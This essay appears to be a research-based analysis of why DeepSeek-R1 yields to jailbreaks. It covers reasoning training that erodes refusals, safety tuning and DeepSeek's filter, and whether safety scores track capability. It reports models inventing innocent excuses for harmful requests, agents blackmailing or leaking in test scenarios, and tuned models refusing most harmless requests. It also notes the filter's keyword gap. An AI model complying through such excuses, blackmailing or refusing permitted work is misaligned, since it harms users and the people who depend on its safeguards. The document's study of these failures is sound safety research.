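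The gap was almost 50 percentage points in DeepSeek's jailbreak test but only 6.5 in the academic one, which could be due to chance. The jailbreaks that R1 wrote for the academic researchers worked 66% to 76% of the time on each of the four models, so they revealed little about which model was more resistant. DeepSeek's templates were better for comparing the models because V3 withstood most of them.

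R1's disadvantage also nearly disappeared in other languages. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. V3 earned 75.3% of the possible points and R1 earned 74.2%. The same scoring gives about 81% for V3 and 74% for R1 on the Chinese and English results above. The gap narrowed because V3 scored lower across the 50 languages, while R1 scored about the same. V3 may have learned to refuse mainly in Chinese and English, or R1's reasoning may have helped it notice harm in languages it had seen less often. Either way, R1's safeguards don't seem to have been damaged in every setting.

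DeepSeek trained R1 separately from V3-Base, not from V3, and reused only some of V3's training examples, so R1 didn't start with V3's safeguards. The two models differ in their reasoning training and probably also in their safety training, though DeepSeek doesn't say in the R1 paper how much safety training V3 had. R1's worse results could come from either difference.

DeepSeek could have partly separated the effects of reasoning training and safety training by publishing more safety scores. It published capability scores for R1-Zero and three intermediate versions of R1, but safety scores only for the finished model. A safety score from just before the last 400 training steps would show how much the safety training helped, and scores from earlier stages would show whether reasoning training had made the model less safe.

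### How reasoning might undo a refusal

Researchers have tested smaller models both before and after reasoning training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared models that already refused harmful requests with versions trained further on harmless problems in mathematics, code or similar subjects. They then gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks.

The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. Yong and Bach used a strict threshold of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, but they applied it to the models both before and after training. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, had trained on only 1,000 examples.

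The models could still recognise harmful requests. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests, they labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe. But in their reasoning they often made up an innocent explanation for the request. When asked for help stealing customers' card details, for example, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of justification that an attacker would normally have to provide. FAR.AI found a similar gap in Grok 4.5 between recognising harmful requests and refusing them.

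The researchers identified patterns in s1.1's internal activity associated with complying and with treating a request as harmful. After the reasoning training, the compliance pattern was much stronger. Each excuse in the model's reasoning tended to weaken the harmfulness pattern and strengthen the compliance pattern. When the researchers artificially restored the harmfulness pattern, the model began to refuse again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed too.

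Self-jailbreaking is only part of the explanation. It appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful harmful answers, depending on the model. The greater tendency to comply was already present at the end of the user's request, before the model had written any reasoning. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from training that made the model more compliant in general, rather than from its chain of reasoning. Yong and Bach note that training on harmless data can weaken refusals in ordinary models too, so this part of the problem may not be specific to reasoning.

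Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for the point at which a refusal disappears. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate from a model's internal state *h* how likely it was to refuse:

*P*(refusal) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here σ is the same function as in CAISI's capability scale. The list of weights *w* and the number *b* come from training the probe on examples of refusals and ordinary answers. The researchers could then track the refusal score at each word or piece of a word in a model's reasoning.

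In poorly defended reasoning models, the score rose as the model considered a harmful request and then stayed high. It dropped sharply only in the last few pieces of text before the answer, at the marker that ends the reasoning. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%.

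Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so a high score may partly reflect a harmful subject rather than a coming refusal. The experiment with the attention heads is more convincing because it changed what the models did. The models also refused more often when the researchers cut the reasoning short, which suggests that the reasoning itself contributes to the problem.

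The two accounts differ. Yong and Bach found that perceived harm declined sentence by sentence during the reasoning, while Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score did not drop until the very end. They measured different things, mostly in different models, so both could be right. Neither team demonstrated its mechanism in the full R1. Yong and Bach tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and limited the reasoning to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), far fewer than R1 often produces.

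R1 was also trained in a different order from the models with the clearest before-and-after results. Those models learned to refuse before their reasoning training, while R1 learned to reason first and got most of its safety training at the end. R1's reasoning training could still have made it more compliant and so harder to teach to refuse, but these experiments didn't test R1's order.

### Reasoning models that kept their safeguards

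Reasoning training does not always destroy refusals. Yin and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Thinking and Microsoft's Phi models showed little or no drop in the refusal score before the answer, and in some cases the score went up. These models had also learned to reason, so their developers must have done something that prevented the drop or reversed it.

A small number of safety examples can restore the safeguards. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples that had made s1.1 unsafe. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. Yin and colleagues achieved a similar improvement with under 2% of a normal set of safety examples by choosing the ones on which the refusal score fell furthest.

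These results are a problem for the view that R1 simply had too little safety training. R1 may have seen something like 1,000 safety questions in its last stage of training, many more than the 50 examples Yong and Bach used. But the content of the safety training may matter as much as the amount. Yong and Bach gave their model written examples of how to reason about a harmful request, while DeepSeek let R1 write its own answers and scored how safe they were. R1 may also need more safety training because it is bigger, and it was learning to be more helpful at the same time.

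OpenAI's deliberative alignment is the best-known method for training models to reason about safety. It teaches a model the text of the developer's safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before answering. OpenAI described the method in December 2024, about a month before R1's release, and used it for o1. xAI later described a similar approach for Grok 4.20.

In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, o1 gave unsafe answers to 9% of plain questions and 12.1% of jailbroken ones. Jailbreaking therefore raised o1's rate of unsafe answers by about three percentage points, compared with 61 for bare R1. Both are reasoning models of similar capability, so reasoning ability doesn't make a model give in to jailbreaks.

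The comparison is less informative about deliberative alignment itself, because DeepSeek tested o1 through OpenAI's service, with any filters included, and suspected that a strict filter caused many of o1's refusals. The refusals also made o1 much less useful. It refused half of the plain questions and about 80% of the jailbroken ones, and DeepSeek considered a safe, informative answer better than a refusal.

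Later work on smaller models avoids the problem of filters. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested SafePath and STAR-1, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 that other researchers had given safety training designed for reasoning models. Both had perfect safety scores when the text stated the harmful aim outright, but were less reliable when they had to piece the aim together from fragments. A model trained to refuse stated harmful aims can therefore still fail to refuse those it infers, which is a particular concern for reasoning models. Stronger safety training may also make a model less willing to answer harmless requests, according to the study.

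However, safety training for reasoning models doesn't have to reduce capability much. *AdvChain* (2025) compares two small reasoning models before and after such training. The distilled R1's score fell from 51.3% to 49.3% on AIME and from 37.6% to 36.5% on LiveCodeBench, and rose slightly on an easier set of mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost less than two points on each test. If the same is true of larger models, DeepSeek could have addressed its worry about losing programming skill by choosing its safety training carefully rather than doing little of it.

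### Does the type of reasoning training matter?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning harms safety at all. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examined training that rewards only answers a program can check, as R1-Zero's did. It found that models became better at reasoning and stayed at least as safe as before on five tests with adversarial requests. But Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in two models trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone.

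The strength of the tie to the original model might explain the difference. Reinforcement learning of this kind usually includes a penalty for drifting too far:

objective = reward term − *β* × *D*(model, reference)

*D*, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's word choices have moved from a reference model's, and *β* sets the penalty for that distance. A strong penalty keeps the model close to the reference, including in its tendency to refuse. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* derives limits on how much safety a model can lose under such a constraint, and conditions under which it loses none.

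R1's training gave little protection of this kind. DeepSeek set *β* at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty measured only the distance from a recent version, so small changes could add up over thousands of steps. DeepSeek did this to give the model room to explore new ways of solving problems. Even a strong penalty would have preserved few refusals in R1-Zero, because its starting point, V3-Base, had few to preserve.

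Reasoning training can by itself make a model that refuses harmful requests answer most of them, at least in small models and with some training methods. The damage isn't inevitable, since well-chosen safety examples repaired it with little effort and other reasoning models didn't show it. Cisco's suggestion is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that reasoning training weakened R1's safeguards. R1 received its safety rewards late in training, alongside a much larger set of helpfulness questions, which would have been a weak way to teach safety even if reasoning training were harmless.

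This also makes it harder to separate the effects of the technique from the developer's neglect. A developer that knows reasoning training can weaken refusals, and knows a small repair, is responsible for not fixing the problem. DeepSeek was less able to know this, because OpenAI's method had been public for only a few weeks when R1 came out, and the studies that found such small repairs appeared nine months later, in October 2025. DeepSeek can fairly be blamed for releasing R1's weights after its safety training had worked so poorly against jailbreaks, if it had run those tests by then. The published safety report includes results from April 2025, so at least some of its testing came after the release.

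## What changes when only the safeguards change?

Running the same safety test on one model before and after adding a safeguard is a cleaner method than comparing R1 with V3. Both versions start with the same capability, so a large change in the safety score almost certainly comes from the safeguard. DeepSeek did this with the filter around its service, and several research groups have done it by giving R1 models more safety tuning.

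### DeepSeek's filter

*DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek's "risk control system", which checks conversations in two steps. First, software compares each user message with a list of keywords common in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to V3, along with 11 safety standards. V3 then assesses whether the answer breaks any of them, and the service uses this assessment to decide whether to withdraw the exchange. The standards cover subjects such as illegal activity, discrimination and false medical advice, and the first includes a warning that the user may have manipulated the model. V3 does not review a harmful exchange if the user's message matches nothing on the keyword list.

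DeepSeek tested both models on the questions from its safety report, with the filter off and on. The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is the share of safe answers that deal with the question, calculated by subtracting the unsafe answers and the refusals from 100.

| Model and test | Filter | Unsafe | Refused | Safe and useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain questions | Off | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 |
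| R1, plain questions | On | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 |
| R1, jailbreaks | Off | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| R1, jailbreaks | On | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| V3, jailbreaks | Off | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| V3, jailbreaks | On | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |

On jailbroken questions, the filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3% and raised refusals from 1.9% to 87.3%. Safe, useful answers fell from 12.2% to 8.4%, so the whole safety gain came from refusals. If R1 gave the same answers in both runs, the filter also blocked about three in ten of its safe, useful answers.

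Few people would mind a service refusing a jailbroken request, but it would matter more if the filter often withdrew answers to harmless questions. DeepSeek's test contains only risky questions, so it can't be used to measure how often that happens.

With the filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbroken questions than to plain ones. xAI reported the same odd pattern for Grok 4.1. For R1, the extra text of a jailbreak may make a keyword match more likely, and V3 has instructions to look for manipulation.

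The effect on HarmBench was just as large. R1's safety score rose from 35%, the lowest of the six models DeepSeek compared, to 89.3%, above o1 (84%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3%). R1's weights were the same in both cases, but DeepSeek counted a refusal by a filter as a safe response.

All of these figures come from DeepSeek, which also wrote the questions, the keyword list and the safety standards. The list may therefore fit DeepSeek's questions better than it would fit other people's. DeepSeek also attached the jailbreak templates at random, which is an easier test than facing an attacker who looks for gaps. Struppek and colleagues later broke V4-Pro's safeguards through DeepSeek's official service at least 98% of the time, although the service may no longer have used the same filter.

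The filter doesn't come with R1's downloadable weights, so DeepSeek published the filter's review instructions and advised other companies to build a similar one. Tests of the weights alone would therefore miss some of DeepSeek's safety work.

### RealSafe-R1

A filter blocks bad answers but doesn't change the model. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added safety tuning to five of the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The five models have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters.

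The researchers started with requests that an existing safety dataset labelled as unsafe, and added jailbreak prompts from a second collection. They sent all of these to the full R1 and told it to look for risks as it reasoned and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. They kept R1's reasoning and answer only when it explicitly refused, which left 10,000 examples for plain requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They then trained the distilled models to imitate these examples in a single pass, which took only about 117 updates at 128 examples each.

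R1 could generate its own safety training examples because its reasoning often identified the risk in a request even when it complied. Yong and Bach found that smaller models also identified risks and then complied. Zhang and colleagues preferred a simple instruction to a detailed set of policies like the ones in OpenAI's deliberative alignment. When they gave R1 such policies, its reasoning sometimes misclassified a harmful request into a less restricted category.

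The table shows each model before and after the extra tuning. The harm scores come from StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and run from 0 (harmless) to 1. The attack is PAIR, which is adaptive. The last two columns come from XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous.

| Parameters | Harm score, plain requests | Harm score, adaptive attack | Harmful requests fully refused | Harmless requests fully refused |
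|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18% → 72% |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 35.5% → 98% | 8.4% → 88.8% |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 24.5% → 87% | 6.8% → 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 24.5% → 87% | 4.8% → 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 26.5% → 81% | 4.8% → 18.8% |

Every model's harm score on plain requests fell to zero, but the last column shows a serious side effect. The 7-billion-parameter model refused almost nine in ten harmless requests, including many that any assistant should answer. One of the larger models refused to say how best to carry out a risky plan.

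Youden's J, which Weidener and colleagues used to score Grok 4.20, subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. For the largest model it rose from

0.265 − 0.048 = 0.217 to 0.810 − 0.188 = 0.622

so that model became much better at telling the two apart. For the 7-billion-parameter model it fell from 0.271 to 0.092. That model had mostly learned to refuse, and a test made up only of harmful requests would have given it an excellent score. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise in needless refusals as slight, which is far too generous to their smaller models. They suggest that it happened because their training set contained no harmless requests.

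Needless refusals on this scale are avoidable. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to safety-train the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1. The resulting model did much better on safety tests and still scored 98% on XSTest's harmless requests.

The zero on plain requests is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When the researchers tried 254 harmful requests from real ChatGPT conversations, the largest model still complied fully with 31.8% of them, down from 49.8%. Real users' requests are probably less blatant than those researchers write for tests, and the tuning had concentrated on requests with clearly unacceptable aims.

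The extra tuning had little effect on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that the average score on five benchmarks stayed level or rose for every size of model. But that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and scores on it rose by three to eight points. The average for mathematics, science and coding alone fell by about one point in three of the models and two points in the smallest, and rose by one point in the 14-billion-parameter model. Some of these small losses may be noise, since the AIME mathematics test has only 30 problems.

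### Why some studies found a loss of reasoning ability

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Safety Tax*. They trained each of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. They compared two kinds of examples: one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and one from SafeChain, an earlier dataset with long chains of reasoning written by a distilled R1. The table shows the results for DeepSeek's distilled model and the Qwen model that Huang and colleagues treated as its starting point.

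| Version | GPQA score (science) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| Distilled R1 | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| Distilled R1 + short refusals | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| Distilled R1 + SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |

The short refusals made the model much safer but erased everything it had gained on GPQA from imitating R1. SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only one point, but the model still gave harmful answers to 42% of requests. Huang and colleagues call this loss of ability the "safety tax" and suspect that a trade-off is unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

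RealSafe-R1 shows that safety training need not greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. The style of the training examples probably explains the difference. A reasoning model trained on short, identical pieces of reasoning may learn to reason less about everything. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having R1 write the examples, so the distilled models practised refusing in the style they already used.

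The training settings may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as RealSafe-R1's, so each update moved the model further, and they went through their examples five times instead of once. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's distilled model lost only one point with SafeChain under the same settings.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on safe answers copied directly from R1 barely improved safety. The researchers identified five risky patterns in the copied material, and models became much safer once those patterns were addressed. They also found that short or template-based reasoning could improve safety about as much as long reasoning. This agrees with the low harm rate Huang and colleagues got from short refusals, but it doesn't show how such examples affect the rest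 of a model's reasoning.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put most of their effort into choosing examples. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. They gave R1 each request along with the relevant safety policy, and GPT-4o scored its answers for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three. They cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of subjects and sources.

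Training on those 1,000 examples raised the safety scores of five distilled R1 models by an average of 40 percentage points and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1 points. Some individual losses were larger. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, but its GPQA score fell from 46% to 41.4% and its score on a coding test fell from 73.8% to 68.3%.

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) independently tested the same dataset and confirmed both the large safety gain for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 and the loss on GPQA. The dataset raised the safety score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different design, by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the distilled R1. Granite was safer to begin with, so it had less to gain, but the distilled R1 still ended with a higher score. The researchers think the examples suited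 the distilled model because R1 had written them, and they showed that the text was more predictable to that model than to Granite.

Jia and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the STAR-1 requests. The model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for safety, instead of imitating fixed answers. The distilled R1 became safer and did slightly better on AIME. DeepSeek used the same general method in the last stage of R1's training, so reinforcement learning itself probably didn't cause that stage's poor results. The rewards, the mix of questions or the short length of the stage are more likely causes.

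### Do small models tell us about the full R1?

Most of these studies used distilled models because the full R1 is too large for most research groups to train. The distilled models share R1's style of reasoning but not its safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples from R1, without R1's reinforcement learning or any documented safety training.

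Distillation can also damage a model's existing refusal behavior. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the distilled model it examined did worse on every safety test than the model DeepSeek had built it from. Some of the gain from retuning may therefore come from repairing damage that the full R1 never suffered.

In the RealSafe-R1 results, the share of harmful requests from real conversations that models complied with after the same tuning rose steadily with model size, from 6.6% in the smallest to 31.8% in the largest. The adaptive attack also worked best on the largest model. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, might therefore gain less from 15,000 examples than these smaller models did. But needless refusals were much rarer in the larger models, so the full R1 might also lose less usefulness from the tuning.

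The most direct evidence comes from the telecommunications company China Unicom. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied the same tuning to the full R1 and all six distilled models. They used about 50,000 examples, mixing safety material with ordinary reasoning problems to preserve the models' reasoning ability.

The full R1 improved more than any of the distilled models at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, from about 71% to 92% correct. Its refusal rate on risky questions rose by 13 points to about 81%, also the largest gain. Its GPQA score fell by 1.8 points. Large models can evidently learn from this kind of tuning, so the small-model studies did not succeed only because their models were small.

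These tests were in Chinese and emphasised the harms that matter to Chinese regulators, and the reported results don't cover jailbreaks. R1 already gave very few harmful answers to such questions, so a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that it became much safer. The paper also overstates the average rise in refusals across all seven models. It reports 18.39 percentage points, but the rates in its own table, 60.54% and 68.93%, differ by 8.39.

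Huawei and Zhejiang University also retuned the full R1 in September 2025. The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that they used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and that performance fell by less than 1%. Huawei said the model was nearly 100% successful at resisting common harmful requests, a category that includes politically sensitive speech. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) gives the number of common threats as 14. When the harmful requests were disguised, the success rate dropped to about 40%.

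Huawei made these claims about its own product, and avoiding political subjects does not make a model safer in the sense that HarmBench measures. Still, Huawei had little reason to understate its success against disguised requests, so the 40% figure is probably not too low. It suggests that even a well-funded attempt to retune the full R1 left it fairly easy to jailbreak.

### How much work a large gain takes

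Teaching a model to refuse plain harmful requests seems to take surprisingly little training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics processors, or six processor-hours. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight much faster chips for a model four times the size. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, about 0.1% of the 805,000 that DeepSeek used when it restarted R1's training from V3-Base.

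If the cost rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the same training on the full R1 would take about

6 × (671 / 8) ≈ 500

processor-hours. This is only a rough guide, because the full model has a different design and might need more examples. Even ten times as much would be a small expense for a company that trains models of this size. Most of the work lies in choosing the examples and checking for side effects, and the processor time doesn't include either.

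These experiments provide good evidence that safety effort affects the safety score, which is one part of the claim about developer priority. The same models became much safer after targeted work, with little change in capability. But the amount of effort does not reliably predict the score. Zhang and colleagues compared RealSafe-R1 with an 8-billion-parameter model tuned on SafeChain, a dataset of 40,000 examples. The SafeChain model had a harm score of 0.19 on plain requests and 0.68 under the adaptive attack, while RealSafe-R1 scored 0.00 and 0.25 with fewer than half as many examples. A developer that cares about safety could spend more than its rivals on tuning and still get a worse score because it chose its examples badly.

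The dates also affect how far DeepSeek can claim not to have known about a repair. STAR-1 appeared in April 2025, six months before Yong and Bach's small repair. That was probably too late to influence R1-0528 in May, but early enough to influence V3.1, which CAISI tested that September and apparently found no harder to jailbreak. DeepSeek may have tried something similar without success, but by then it could not have thought that a repair was unknown or very expensive.

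The small repairs offer much less protection against a determined attacker than against plain requests. The largest RealSafe-R1 model had a harm score of zero on plain requests but 0.27 under the adaptive attack, and attackers have stronger methods than the one in that test. The gap was wider for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which scored 0.04 on plain requests in the same tests but 0.75 under attack, slightly worse than the distilled R1 before any retuning. STAR-1 tested its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, so their high scores are weak evidence that they would resist attacks that adapt. Teaching a model to refuse plain requests takes little extra training, but none of these studies produced an R1 model that reliably withstood a persistent attacker. People can also remove the safety tuning from open-weight models by training them further.

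## Across many models, does the safety score track capability or the developer?

Retraining one model shows what safety tuning can do, but finding out how much of the difference between the models people use comes from tuning requires comparing many models from many developers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Safetywashing*. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

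### One capability score for 26 models

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's capability. They ran 26 chat models, all with public weights, on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting the average score on each one and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models out the most. This sum is the first principal component:

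capability of model *i* = Σ *wⱼ* × *zᵢⱼ*

where *zᵢⱼ* is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *wⱼ* is the weight of that benchmark. The method works well when models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the others. Here the single number captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 benchmarks.

Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety test, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the capability ranking agreed with each safety ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

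Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. Tests that use attacks or harmful requests split into two groups. The table includes base models for which the researchers gave an overall figure.

| Test | What counts as success | Correlation, chat models | Correlation, base models |
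|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (questions written to fool earlier models) | Right answer | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| AdvGLUE (questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions) | Right answer | 0.66 | – |
| HarmBench, plain requests | No harmful answer | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | No harmful answer | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by a language model | No harmful answer | −0.43 | −0.79 |
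| HarmBench, jailbreaks found by numerical search | No harmful answer | −0.28 | −0.62 |

The jailbreaks were static "transfer" attacks, prepared in advance on other models, so none of them adapted to the model under test. They therefore don't fit Ren and colleagues' description of the difference, which is that safety scores track capability for static attacks but not for dynamic ones. The study lacks results for adaptive attacks on chat models.

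The benchmarks' different definitions of success explain the split better. ANLI and AdvGLUE consist of ordinary questions about language, and more capable models get more of them right. The typos and distractions hardly affect the correlation with capability, which was 0.62 for the same questions without them. HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and skill at answering questions doesn't help with that.

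The study compares fixed and adaptive attacks on image classifiers. Scores had a correlation with general accuracy of 0.98 on a fixed set of confusing photographs and −0.42 under an attack that recalculates its changes for each model. The type of attack may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers used ordinary classifiers for the first test and ones trained to resist attacks for the second.

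The HarmBench correlations for chat models are too imprecise to show that capability makes models less safe. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.18 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.2, and only the −0.43 correlation is clearly below zero. The true uncertainty is greater because the models aren't independent. They come from eight developers, and eight of the 26 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. All 26 date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The results do rule out a strong tendency for more capable models to refuse more, at least among these models.

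### How effort can pass for capability

Capability and safety can be correlated even if capability has no effect on safety. In an invented example, each unit of safety effort adds 20 points to a model's safety score, and nothing else affects it. The first four developers put in effort in proportion to their models' capability. The fifth puts little safety effort into a model as capable as the best of the other four.

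| Model | Capability | Effort | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 20 |

Among the first four models, the correlation between capability and safety is exactly 1. Adding model E lowers it to 0.47, or to 0.39 if we use ranks as Ren and colleagues did. Someone who saw only the capability and safety columns would wrongly conclude from the first four models that capability determines safety, or from all five that it helps somewhat.

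Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose that the true relationship is

score = *α* + *β* × capability + *γ* × effort + chance

where *β* is the real effect of capability and *γ* the real effect of effort. If we leave out effort and fit a straight line to capability and score, the slope of the line will on average be

*b* = *β* + *γδ*

where *δ* is how much effort rises, on average, with each extra unit of capability. In words, the apparent effect of capability is its real effect plus a share of the credit that belongs to effort. In the example, *β* is 0 and *γ* is 20. Among the first four models *δ* is 1, so the slope is 20. With model E, *δ* falls to 0.47 and the slope to 9.4.

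No statistical method could separate capability from effort using only the first four models, because the two columns are identical. With model E they differ, and a calculation that includes both correctly gives an effect of 0 for capability and 20 for effort. Models like R1 are informative for the same reason. This analysis is difficult outside the example because hardly anyone has measured effort.

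The bias can also hide a real effect. If the most capable models in a sample received less safety tuning than the others, *δ* is negative, and capability could improve safety scores without the correlation showing it. Ren and colleagues' sample may have this problem. Its most capable model was Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, and Mistral had taken no specific safety measures with its earlier 7B model. The three Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had tuned heavily for safety, ranked in the middle or lower on capability. So neither a correlation near zero nor a high one proves whether capability affects safety scores.

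### Studies since 2024

Later studies mostly find that capability poorly predicts whether a model will do something harmful. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of only 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings but was among the least safe. Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most of the models rated above it.

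Researchers use the labels "capability" and "alignment" loosely. *PropensityBench* treats LMArena's ratings as a measure of capability, while Ren and colleagues listed them among the "alignment" benchmarks and found a fairly strong correlation with capability (0.62).

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. R1 scored high on capability and moderate on safety. The report also compares models' knowledge of dangerous biology with how often they refuse harmful questions, and suggests that the two may be independent.

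The most recent results are from *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores 15 models on capability and on safety, meaning how well they avoid physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 higher on safety. Both comparisons hold the developer constant, and the more capable model was slightly less safe in one and slightly safer in the other. Across developers, the most capable model, GPT-6.1-sol, was barely safer than Kimi K2.6, although it led by 1.06 points on capability.

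Wang and colleagues ran the closest study to a direct successor to *Safetywashing*, using models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with GPQA and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also tested 21 models on fictional scenarios in which an agent could blackmail someone or leak information. More capable models tended to do worse on these scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety.

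Among models from the same developer, the average correlation between capability and safety was −0.14 in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and 0.26 on a jailbreak test. After adjusting for capability, the differences between developers were larger on jailbreaks than on blackmail. We would expect this pattern if something about the developer mattered more than capability.

An average near zero can still hide strong patterns that cancel out. Wang and colleagues list scores for 18 models on GPQA and on AgentHarm, where a higher safety score means that the agent completed less of a harmful task. The rank correlation calculated from these scores is only 0.11. But the six OpenAI models rank in the same order on both tests, from o3-mini at the top to GPT-4o mini at the bottom, while the order of the three Meta models on one test is exactly reversed on the other.

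| Meta model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 0.39 |

Six models would line up this neatly by chance once in 720 times, but three would do so once in six, and searching a table for patterns will turn up some by chance. Even if the OpenAI pattern is real, it doesn't show that capability caused the safety, because OpenAI may have put more safety work into its stronger models. Comparing models from one developer removes differences between companies, but not differences in the effort a company puts into each model.

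Wang and colleagues also found that models that completed fewer harmful tasks on AgentHarm tended to resist jailbreaks on a separate test, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for capability. This suggests a common cause other than capability, and safety tuning is an obvious candidate. The estimate is rough because it depends on which developers are in the sample. Resampling the developers gave a range from 0.17 to 0.97.

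The R-Judge benchmark tests whether a model can recognise danger by asking it whether another agent's recorded behaviour was unsafe. Scores on this test, by contrast, rose clearly with capability (a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU). Together with the 0.82 for ETHICS, this suggests that capable models are better at knowing what is harmful. But Grok 4.5 recognised harmful requests and answered some of them anyway, so a benchmark that tests only recognition can make a model look safer than it is.

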